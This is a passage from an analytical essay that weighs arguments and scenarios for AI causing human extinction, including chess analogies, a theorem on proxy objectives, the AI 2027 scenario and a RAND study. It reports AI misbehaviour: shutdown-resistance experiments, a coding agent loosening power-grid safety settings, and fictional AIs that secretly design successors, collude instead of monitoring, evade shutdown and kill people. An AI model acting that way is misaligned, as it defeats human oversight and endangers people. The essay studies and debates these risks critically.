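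The world also has no fixed set of allowed moves, which could favour either side. The stronger player has more options that nobody has thought of, and the exception for noughts and crosses suggests that extra intelligence should help most in such an open setting. But the weaker side has more options too. A chess novice is not allowed to bring in a thousand friends, leave the room or unplug the computer, but people opposing an AI might be able to do such things. Physical work also takes time, however fast the AI plans.

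Some events are unpredictable for any intelligence. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, from AI Impacts, works through an idealised game. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After twelve bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks, so no planner could choose a shot that would make the thirteenth bounce go a certain way. This rules out long plans that depend on every detail, but a good pinball player uses the flippers to correct the ball's course rather than planning thirteen bounces ahead. A clever adversary could also correct its plans along the way, as long as its first mistakes did not give it away.

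The chess analogy may mislead most about the starting position. A grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks can lose to a decent club player. At the start of any conflict with AI, people would control almost all of the resources, including the power stations, factories and armies. Predicting that people would lose therefore requires assuming either that the AI's advantage in skill is large enough to make up for this, or that people will have handed over many of these resources by then.

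### Whether advantages have decided real conflicts

There is no record of contests between people and superintelligences, so proponents draw on other contests, such as the one between humans and other species. Readers debated this comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). One commenter wrote that early humans were for a long time more intelligent than other animals but not more powerful than all of them combined. Then one further jump in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* wreak havoc across the globe. The commenter suggested that AI might have a similar tipping point, after which resistance would quickly become hopeless.

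Another reader doubted that humans are more powerful than all other organisms together, and calculated that people use about 19.6 terawatts of power, or 0.7% of what all organisms use. The first replied that power means the ability to change the world according to one's preferences, and that humans clearly lead on this measure. That seems the better definition for this argument. The comparison between humans and other species supports the claim that a lead in intelligence can become a lead in control, but its implications for extinction are much less clear. People have wiped out many species, often without meaning to, but rats and mosquitoes have survived centuries of efforts to eradicate them. Other species also could not foresee humans, discuss them or decide against creating them.

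Conflicts between human societies are a closer match in some ways, because both sides could plan. A common example is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire, in which a small force with better technology defeated a far larger one, helped by tens of thousands of local allies and by smallpox, which killed a large part of the population during the war. The conquest did not wipe out the population, and more than a million people still speak the Aztecs' language. The United States had an enormous lead in technology in Vietnam and Afghanistan but did not get what it wanted in either. These cases suggest that a broad advantage raises the odds of winning, but how much depends on what else each side has.

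Proponents can answer that a superintelligence's lead would be far larger than any lead one human society has had over another. That may be true, but the historical record has no examples of such a lead, so the forecast rests on extrapolation. This can justify taking the possibility seriously, but not the near-certainty that chess ratings give.

### A theorem with no path in it

An argument for an outcome can also leave the path open by relying on a theorem instead of an analogy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) proves a theorem about what happens when a very capable agent pursues an objective that only approximates what people want.

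In the model, a designer has preferences over outcomes. These preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent receives a proxy, which might be written in code or learned from human ratings. The agent learns how its environment works and chooses the course of action with the highest expected score on the proxy. The objective is consequentialist in the sense that the score depends only on the outcome, not on what the agent did to get there. The theorem doesn't cover objectives that score the actions themselves, such as one that rewards imitating people.

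Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first, the contemporary value, is the best result from an agent that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. A robot with an untrained neural network, for instance, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. They call this value contemporary because it is roughly how things stand before anyone deploys an AI. The second, the primordial value, is the best result from an agent that understands the environment perfectly but maximises an objective unrelated to the designer's. A superintelligent robot of this kind might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. In the cases they have in mind, the primordial value is close to zero. They set a safety threshold between the two values and count any result below it as catastrophic.

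The main theorem states how much information about the designer's preferences the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1 / p) × D(V, v)

Here V is the safety threshold, and v is the primordial value plus half of its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, applied to two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. D grows as v approaches zero. Finally, p is the chance that a capable agent aiming for exactly the most attainable outcome would get it, averaged over the environments the agent might face.

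In the formula, D reflects how much information the proxy needs to pick out a safe outcome. But that outcome may be impossible in the agent's environment, so the proxy also has to rank substitutes, and the agent will go through about 1/p of them before finding one it can reach. For an AI that writes code, Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the ranking might need millions or billions of entries.

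The conclusion is sensitive to those illustrative figures. If V is 0.5, v is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the formula gives about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if v is astronomically small as well.

The theorem also assumes that the designer's preferences about different outcomes are statistically independent, so that learning that one outcome is terrible gives no hint about any other. But human preferences are correlated, since anyone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. A second theorem allows some generalisation by sorting outcomes into groups, with the same preference throughout a group and no connection between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be very large, assuming that outcomes in the same group are about equally attainable. That assumption is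 plausible for small groups of near-identical outcomes, but much less so for a group as broad as "everyone is alive and the lights are on", which an agent could reach in countless ways. The theorems therefore do not settle how far a system can generalise from what people have told it, which is the subject of much of the dispute about alignment.

The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that most objectives lead to disaster when a competent agent pursues them. This assumption is stated as the primordial value being far below the contemporary value. The theorem shows that, given such a gap, an approximately right objective may not be enough.

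The results apply less directly to actual AI systems than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, they apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. But Marklund and colleagues acknowledge in the conclusion that companies usually stop training early and then deploy systems that no longer learn, and that such systems are not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective. They leave it to future work to determine whether these systems behave as if they were. The designer in the model also states the objective only once, before the agent learns about its environment, whereas a real developer can keep correcting the objective and the agent can ask about it. A third theorem shows that, under mild conditions, some limit on the agent's capabilities gives better results than having no AI at all, even with very little information about preferences, but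 it does not show how to find that limit.

"Catastrophic" here means "below the threshold", and the paper's example is a coding agent that loosens the safety settings on a power grid to reduce the number of recorded outages, which risks a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues add that developers can usually fix any one failure once they have identified it, so no particular disaster is inevitable. But there are too many possible failures to list in advance, which is a respectable reason for leaving the path open. An argument for extinction would also need premises about how much power the agent has and why nobody stops it, because people appear in the model only as the designer and, at most, as part of an environment that the agent already understands.

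### The charge that nothing could prove it wrong

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in November 2025 about the book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and their essay opens by acknowledging that critics think their work will destroy the world. They have a financial interest in those critics being wrong, which is a reason to check the essay's evidence carefully.

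Barnett and colleagues make a narrower demand than Heidy Khlaaf, who asks for falsifiable claims. They ask that the theory behind the forecast also make predictions about earlier systems, so that people can test it before the end. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence of an existing hostile superintelligence. In their view, Soares and Yudkowsky failed to anticipate language models or how easily companies would make them behave in a friendly way, and then said that their theory had been compatible with all this all along. Soares and Yudkowsky do not count friendly behaviour today as evidence against the theory, because the AI might be pretending. Barnett and colleagues reply that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

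Barnett and colleagues also reject the evidence that Soares and Yudkowsky do offer, a list of six kinds of misbehaviour that includes blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and Grok's spell of antisemitism. Soares and Yudkowsky take these as signs of alien drives, but Barnett and colleagues think they look distinctly human. They add that AI systems have become much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 through ordinary trial and error. They also expect a long period in which AIs, like Microsoft today, can resist control in some circumstances but could not take over the world.

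*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line commentary that S.K. posted on LessWrong, is the fullest published reply. Its best point is that no known AI system can yet survive without people or take over, so we learn little from the fact that none has tried. S.K. also argues that human-like drives would not be very reassuring, since human societies have endorsed genocide. In *AI 2027*, the company does proceed by trial and error, but the misalignment appears in a version whose reasoning nobody can read.

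Yudkowsky had made a more general reply before the essay appeared. In his 2024 parable *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, the spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme tells doubters to ignore elaborate theories and look at the data, which show that everyone who invested got back 144% after two years. Expecting the payments to continue also depends on a theory, that whatever produced them will keep working. The same is true of expecting AI to stay friendly as it becomes more powerful. But investors who distrust a Ponzi scheme can audit its accounts, and the parable works because readers already know that an audit would find fraud. It doesn't show that an audit of AI systems would find a comparable problem.

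These replies defend the theory but also weaken the evidence for it. If good behaviour by weak systems is almost no evidence about strong ones, then bad behaviour by weak systems is little evidence either, and the six examples lose most of their value. A proponent who wants to count the blackmail has to give at least a little weight to the millions of uneventful conversations too. The critics face a similar difficulty. Two people might both expect highly capable, goal-directed AI and disagree only about whether it will kill everyone. Until it arrives they predict the same observations, so if either view is untestable against the other, both are. The pessimist can point out that their side expected powerful AI when most people did not, but that isn't evidence against an optimist who expected it too.

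Instrumental convergence does make one prediction about present systems, that some will avoid being switched off. Thorstad reviews the evidence in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). In the most comprehensive study, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

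A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. The resistance also disappeared when the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced with something more capable. A system that valued its own survival should have resisted more on hearing that. The results fit confusion about conflicting instructions better than self-preservation. At least one part of the theory can therefore be tested, and this evidence counts against it, although Thorstad warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single task in which nothing serious was at stake.

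### Why few people write the story down

Few proponents describe a path, even if they have one in mind. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has written some of the better-known accounts of how AI could go wrong, once offered some guesses about why. Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, so people prefer vaguer stories that might be right. Concrete stories are also hard and slow to write, and it isn't clear what anyone would do with them. Many of the people most interested in the future expect AI to improve so abruptly that there is little to narrate. Finally, any story written in a reasonable time will contain a mistake that is obvious to a reader with the right background, and it is demoralising to write something knowing that a specialist will find the mistake and others will use it to discredit the whole view.

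These reasons for silence are believable whether the argument is good or bad, and the last one deserves some suspicion. If specialists can fix each mistake they find and the story still ends the same way, the details did not matter, but if every version fails at the same point, they have found an important problem. To find out which is true, someone has to write several versions and show them to specialists.

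Some proponents reply that fine detail is the wrong kind of evidence to ask for. People warned of a flood want to know how reliable the warning is, which direction the water will come from and where the high ground is. They don't need the equations of fluid dynamics. This is true of floods because people have seen many and know how rising water ruins houses. For AI, the equivalent evidence might be whether oversight is keeping up with capability, or whether more capable systems are harder to correct. Such evidence can justify concern and even expensive precautions. But how these problems could lead to extinction is less familiar than how rising water ruins houses, so that step needs its own argument.

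### A short test

Four questions help to decide whether an argument may leave its path open.

1. *Has the stated advantage led to the stated outcome before, in cases similar enough to count?* For chess it has, thousands of times. For superintelligence there are only loose comparisons, which support "might" better than "will".
2. *Do all the possible paths go through the same step?* If blocking one path leaves many unrelated ones, nobody needs to know which the system would take. If every path needs the same thing, such as machines that can keep their own power supply running, then that thing is a premise, and the author has to state it and defend it.
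3. *Is the conclusion stronger than the mechanism?* A reason to seek power supports a forecast of conflict. Defeat, and then the death of everyone, are further claims.
4. *What observation would make the author less confident?* It can be a modest one, such as capable models accepting shutdown when they have a clear chance to avoid it. An author who cannot name any is asking for trust.

Soares's argument does reasonably well on the second question, since he acknowledges that the danger depends on machines that no longer need people. It does worse on the first, because the superintelligence, unlike the chess champion in his comparison, has no track record. His critics would do better to press him on that than to demand the exact sequence of moves.

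## Writing a scenario forward from the present

Authors who describe specifically how AI could end humanity usually start from the present and repeatedly ask what would happen next. Military and business planners have used this method since the 1950s, though mainly to find out which of their plans would still work if something unexpected happened.

### Futures that nobody predicts

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, popularised the word "scenario" in this sense. He wrote out ways a nuclear war might begin, escalate and end. Generals had never fought one, and Kahn wanted them to notice choices they had not considered. The oil company Shell later took up the method, and in the early 1970s Pierre Wack's team described several contrasting futures to its managers, including one in which oil-producing countries cut supply and drove up the price. When this happened in late 1973,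 Shell by most accounts adjusted faster than its rivals, although Wack had not predicted the war that led to it.

A planner begins by choosing driving forces, the uncertain features of the world that matter most to the decision. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends the method for AI risk, combines three arrival times for AGI (about five years, about twenty, or no sign of it) with three levels of difficulty for alignment to get nine futures. The planner then asks how a policy would do in each. It helps to consider the forces together, because someone who wants AGI to come late if alignment is hard might want it sooner if alignment is easy. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 forces with 47 possible values between them, which makes more than 15 million futures, and they needed a survey of experts and a computer to reduce these to four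 stories.

The method is good for testing defences because the planner does not need to know which future will happen. But a set of possible futures is poor evidence that any one of them is likely. Someone who offers a scenario as a reason to expect catastrophe is making a stronger claim than Wack made for his scenarios.

### What an AI scenario has to contain

1. *Starting conditions.* Describe what AI systems can do on the first day, and which safeguards exist. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) cites RAND researchers who concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards in the command systems. They added that this could change if AI models became part of the decision chain or got into the systems without permission. A story about nuclear war therefore has to include one of those changes as an event.
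2. *Actors and incentives.* List the companies, governments and AI systems that matter, and what each wants and knows.
3. *Decision points.* Find the moments when somebody could choose differently, and explain the choice they make.
4. *What defenders do.* Let them react at every step, with the AI tools they would have by then. A common fault is to give the AI new abilities in each chapter while everyone else goes on behaving as they did in the first.
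5. *Where the story could stop.* Mark each place where one refusal, discovery or failed experiment would end the danger, and say why it doesn't.

### Draft, objection and repair

The first draft of a scenario nearly always has gaps, and *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) shows how to work on them. Michael Nielsen, of the Astera Institute, starts with a deliberately simple story in which a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to help cause a pandemic. He then raises a sceptic's objections, and after each one he either answers it or repairs the story.

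The sceptic first says that developers will train their systems to refuse. Nielsen replies that the scenario does not depend on any particular developer. Armies, open-source groups and people who dislike limits on knowledge may all want an unrestricted system, and removing the restrictions from an existing model can be cheap. He concedes the objection that nobody knows whether such a disease is possible, and argues only that there is a considerable chance it is.

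Nielsen also answers the sceptic's doubt that anyone really wants the world to end. He cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, whose leaders moved from predicting an apocalypse to trying to start one. Their attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than they hoped. Nielsen thinks such groups have mostly lacked competence, which an AI could supply.

The last objection, which Nielsen considers the best, is that society would prevent the attack by other means, such as police work and controls on laboratory equipment, and that the defenders would have superintelligence too. Nielsen accepts that responding to problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions and will keep working in the short term. But he replies that AI may improve faster than institutions can adapt.

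The argument now depends on that claim about speed, which was not in the first draft. Nielsen says he does not intend the scenario to convince anyone, but both sides can now see from it what to argue about. It also shows that repairs can make a story more or less likely. Naming several groups that might build an unrestricted system makes it more likely, because only one of them has to do so. But if the author adds that institutions respond too slowly, the story becomes less likely, because one more thing has to go wrong. An author should keep count of repairs like this one, which add a requirement.

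### How *AI 2027* came about, and how it ends

The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to the middle of 2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped that draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

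The team says its goal is predictive accuracy, and that the story is only one of many possible futures. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that most fiction tries to entertain or prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would actually happen. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team wrote what it thought most likely on the large questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how involved governments would get. He said it then filled in many details that it knew were individually unlikely.

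The team wrote the dark ending first and added a hopeful one later. Lifland recalled that they tried for a while to write a good ending in which alignment took more than two or three months to solve, but could not make the politics believable. Scenario writing is meant to uncover problems like this, though the result only shows what a handful of people found believable.

In the dark ending, an AI called Agent-4 turns out to have its own goals. It stays inside the company that built it and secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve those goals. Lifland reasons that an escaped AI would have few chips and might put the world on alert, while one that stays inside the leading company can end up advising the government. A committee of company and government representatives sees warning signs and votes to continue. By 2028 Agent-5 is directing a boom in robot factories, with official permission.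 In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange what looks like a peace deal but is really a compromise between the two AIs. In mid-2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

Defenders are active until the autumn of 2027, when an employee leaks the warning signs to the *New York Times* and officials agree to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres. After that they do very little. In December 2027 Agent-5 decides against an open coup because people could probably still shut it down. They never try, since Agent-5 is useful and likeable and China is close behind. The claim that they wouldn't try is a judgement about politics and trust, and has little to do with computer science.

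### The record by late 2026

Nobody can check the ending of AI 2027 yet, but its early chapters give dates and numbers that can be compared with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, while progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July, with more data, they had raised this figure to about 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best system got 74.5%. The leading company's revenue slightly beat the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion.

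They were assessing their own predictions, but an outside review reached a similar view of an important one. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) concluded that the scenario had correctly predicted the uneven success of AI agents, which disappointed as consumer products but improved enormously at research and coding.

The team's forecasts have moved later and then earlier. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out and later slipped to about 2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo changed his forecast for an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the team's forecasts slightly earlier still.

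The biggest change came in November, after the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario, after being behind it in February. The scenario was still closer on this measure than their newer forecasting model. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. All of the forecasters now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In *AI 2027*, it arrives in August of that year.

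This record is a good reason to take the scenario's dates seriously, but a much weaker reason to believe its ending. The team warned that its predictions up to the end of 2026 were far better grounded than the rest, because they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Extending those trends doesn't predict what goals Agent-4 will have or how a frightened committee will vote.

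### Two sentences about the killing

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, complains in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that these stories contain tens of thousands of words on the computer science of misaligned superintelligence but only "two or three vague paragraphs" on the killing. His main example is *AI 2027*. He has always assumed that machines could become better than the best people, but he wants to know whether, how and why they would kill nearly everyone.

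Kaveh is, if anything, too generous about length. *AI 2027* covers the attack and the hunt for survivors in two sentences, but it describes in seven stages how training distorts the models' goals.

He also argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated global attack without being noticed. The secrecy objection is weaker against *AI 2027* than it sounds, because the AI in that scenario builds openly, with governments' approval, and has to hide only the weapons.

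The point about materials is harder to answer. At the end of 2028 the story's factories are making a million robots a month, and by early 2030 the robot economy has filled large parts of the ocean. The team thinks such an economy would double in about a year on its own, and somewhat faster while it can trade with people. If it doubled every six months, it would be making about five million robots a month by early 2030, which is fewer than the number of vehicles the world already makes each month. The economy also produces other things, and its growth might speed up further, but the team's own figures do not obviously lead to machinery filling large parts of the ocean.

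Lifland had answered part of this in the AXRP interview, three months before Kaveh wrote. He does not feel strongly about the date of the killing. He thinks the AI waits until it is sure it can survive without people. The team puts the point of no return in late 2027, and believes that once everyone defers to misaligned systems that run everything, the outcome no longer depends on a particular weapon. On this view, if construction takes ten years longer, the killing happens ten years later. This reply works only if people cannot take back control or shut the AI down in the meantime, and it depends more on that assumption the longer the AI has to wait.

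In Brown's news story, Larsen gave a more direct answer to the question of how. He said he could easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into doing the laboratory work. This explains who would do the work, but not how the work would succeed, which was Eric Xing's doubt.

Lifland also concedes that even if a misaligned AI takes over, the chance that it kills all humans, as it does in *AI 2027*, is less than 50%. He says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would take few of such a system's resources, and it might care about them slightly. Kaveh might have used this concession, but survivors who had permanently lost any say over the future would still have suffered an existential catastrophe. Kaveh's objections are strong against the claim that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but much weaker against the claim that people will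 permanently lose control.

### Thirty details at 90% each

Detail makes a scenario easier to picture and less likely to come true. According to the conjunction rule of probability, two things can never be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Suppose a story has thirty independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all thirty are right is 0.9^30, or about 4%. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes this kind of criticism when it objects that most doomsday scenarios rely on compounding assumptions.

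The details of a good story are not independent. If AI speeds up research dramatically, for example, both an arms race and government involvement become more likely. This can raise the figure well above 4%, but never above the probability of the least likely detail. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI develops in *AI 2027*. By his estimate, then, the story exactly as written is at most 20% likely.

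People often break this rule without noticing. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Tversky and Kahneman published the result in 1983 and called the mistake of judging a combination to be more likely than one of its parts the conjunction fallacy.

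On average, people judged the more detailed event more than three times as likely, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was further from the truth. The story about Poland may have led people to overestimate the probability, or those who saw only the bare event may have underestimated it because they didn't think of a way it could happen. Similarly, *AI 2027* may raise a reader's estimate by describing a possibility they had missed, or just by being a gripping story. One precaution is to write down a probability for the broad outcome, such as permanent loss of control by 2040, before reading any scenario. If the probability rises afterwards, the reader should be able to name the new reason.

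Defenders usually say that a scenario illustrates a class of outcomes and does not have to come true in detail. Armies rehearse a war over Taiwan without expecting a real war to unfold the same way. Lifland described the safety techniques that the company tries in *AI 2027* as an "existence proof", an example of something plausible, and said he was not at all confident that those particular ones would be used. He also pointed out that a story made only of likely events would be unrealistic. If something astonishing has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any one month is that nothing astonishing will happen. But *AI 2027* covers five years, and the chance that all sixty months would be uneventful is only about 16%.

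This is a fair defence of writing scenarios, but it does not give the class a probability, and an author who relies on it has to say what the members of the class have in common. As with deleting premises one at a time, we can change each detail and see whether the ending survives. In *AI 2027* the company's name, the date on which China steals its model and the AI's exact goals could all be different. But the ending requires an AI that passes on its aims to its successor, monitoring systems that fail to expose it, and people who never shut it down. Those requirements are the premises of a mechanism-based argument, and a critic should attack them. There are far fewer than thirty of them, so multiplying their probabilities lowers the total less. Five requirements at 90% each would give 59%, though estimating such a chain has problems of its own.

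### Five families of bad outcomes

The two endings of *AI 2027* share everything up to the autumn of 2027, so they do not give a planner the contrasting futures that Wack gave Shell. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, chose breadth over detail in July 2026. In Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he imagines that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly and sorts the possible reasons into five overlapping families:

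- people use AI to cause a catastrophe
- misaligned AI disempowers people or harms them on a huge scale
- a few people use AI to take control, or end up owning nearly everything
- AI shifts the balance of power towards authoritarian countries
- a "hot mess", in which many things go wrong and no single cause stands out

Barak guesses that if things do go badly, the result will be a hot mess. That kind of failure is the hardest to tell as a story because it has no decisive event.

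Not every scenario in these families is an existential catastrophe. Barak asks about disaster for the United States as well as for humanity, and the United States could lose its dominance without humanity permanently losing its future. Anyone who uses his list to argue that AI could end humanity still has to show which of these outcomes would be irreversible.

Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the story in Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book, because it depends less on a sudden jump in ability and more on a series of systems inside believable institutions. He does not rule out the *AI 2027* scenario, but he thinks recent experience has made it less likely. He argues that when today's models go wrong, the failure is usually related to their assigned task. They misread the instructions or cut corners, but they mostly do not pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing something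 unrelated. He calls this bounded misalignment. As long as misalignment stays bounded, developers can use one AI to watch another without much fear that the two will conspire. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 colludes with Agent-5 instead of monitoring it. Barak and Kokotajlo's team therefore disagree about a specific step, and researchers can look for evidence on it before the systems become superhuman.

Barak considers several futures mainly because a measure that helps in one may do harm in another. Limiting the strongest models to governments and trusted companies makes misuse harder but also concentrates power. Giving many people access spreads power, but it makes misuse easier. A government that had read only *AI 2027* would probably favour tight control, since the story's disasters come from a stolen model and a reckless race. Yet Lifland told AXRP that even the hopeful ending, in which the American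 AI does what its makers want, might leave power highly concentrated.

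## Working backward from extinction

Stories told forward often thin out at the end, as *AI 2027* does, because nothing later in the plot depends on the ending. Backchaining deals with the ending first. The analyst fixes the end state, asks what would have to be true just before it, asks the same about that answer, and goes on until reaching conditions that somebody can observe or prevent today. For human extinction caused by AI, the chain might run like this:

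1. Nobody is alive.
2. Just before that, the last survivors died, including people in remote places and people in hiding.
3. Either something found all of them, or nowhere on Earth could support them any longer.
4. If something found them, it was still searching after governments, power grids and supply chains had collapsed.
5. The AI behind the search therefore had electricity, spare parts and working machines, with hardly anybody left to provide them.
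6. At some earlier date, then, there were machines that could keep an industrial economy going without people.

People can check step 6 now by looking at robots and factories, and a government could try to prevent it. A story told forward can easily leave it out, because each event only has to be believable given the last one. Someone working backward looks for what all stories with the same ending have in common, so they soon have to consider the survivors and the spare parts.

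The method is much worse at motives and dates. Nothing in the chain explains why an AI would go looking for survivors. It can also go wrong wherever it says "either", since an analyst who forgets an alternative will mistake one way of reaching the outcome for the only way. (A fault tree, which draws the same reasoning as a diagram, makes the alternatives easier to see.)

### A hypothesis for RAND to refute

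In May 2025, the RAND Corporation published a study of this kind, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They held this hypothesis because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill everyone.

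They counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of society. They also set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. Gary Marcus asked much the same question sixteen months later. The team examined three routes.

*Nuclear weapons.* Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The smoke would not match the ash from the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Scripps News, by contrast, describes nuclear weapons as generally understood to be capable of killing all humans. RAND's finding about safeguards holds only "at present". Its finding about warhead numbers is more durable because better hacking would not add warheads.

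*Pathogens.* The team was less sure about this scenario. Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat and says the main obstacle would be communities isolating themselves once they saw what was happening. The full report is more guarded. According to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

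*Geoengineering* means deliberately changing the climate. The team found that if AI merely sped up ordinary climate change, people would survive by moving, to the poles if necessary. But deliberate heating on a large enough scale could leave them nowhere to go. The report calls this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

The team did find a physical route to extinction. It did not reject its hypothesis only because AI's part in that route was uncertain. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since any remaining doubt counts in its favour. A fair summary, and Vermeer's own, is that RAND found extinction by AI very hard but not impossible.

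Judging the routes one at a time may also make extinction look harder than it is. The report acknowledges that a capable adversary might combine several methods, none of which would have to cause extinction alone.

### More than 800,000 survivors

Vermeer's most useful contribution is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose a disease kills 99.99% of the people who catch it, and everyone on Earth catches it. With a world population of about 8.2 billion:

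8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors

Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 alive, the disease would have to kill about 99.99995% of people, sparing one in two million instead of one in ten thousand. Even that calculation assumes that everyone is infected. If 1% of people escaped infection, 82 million would survive however deadly the disease was.

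This is a strong objection to any argument that goes from "far worse than any pandemic in history" to "everyone dies". We can't use the Black Death or the 1918 influenza to predict whether a pandemic would kill the last hundredth of a percent of the population, because those people differ from everyone else. They live on islands, have unusual immune systems or have isolated themselves.

The survivors' fate would depend on more than their number. A city of ten million would have about a thousand, enough to find one another, while most villages would have none. The RAND report warns that extinction could remain likely even with a viable population, because so few people would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans had they occurred today. But such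 disasters are rare, so extinction could take a very long time, and the survivors would be rebuilding meanwhile.

### What the AI would need

From the three routes, the RAND team derived four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the aim of causing it
- control of the key physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to get people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough
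- the ability to carry on without people to maintain it

The team concluded that an AI missing any one of these would fail. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The most disputable requirement is the first, that an actor aims at extinction. The Sociable quotes the report as finding that in these three scenarios extinction is not plausible unless an actor intends it. That makes sense for a plan that involves tracking down isolated communities. But Nick Bostrom's paper clip machine and the AIs that Nate Soares describes would cause extinction without aiming at it. RAND did not examine that route, so its first requirement applies only to the routes it did examine.

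The last requirement, which is close to step 6 of the chain above, applies even to an AI willing to perish along with humanity. Such an AI would still have to keep working until everyone was dead, and the team believes, according to The Sociable, that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. Geoengineering may be an exception. The specific capabilities The Sociable lists for that route do not include running without people, presumably because the heating would continue by itself.

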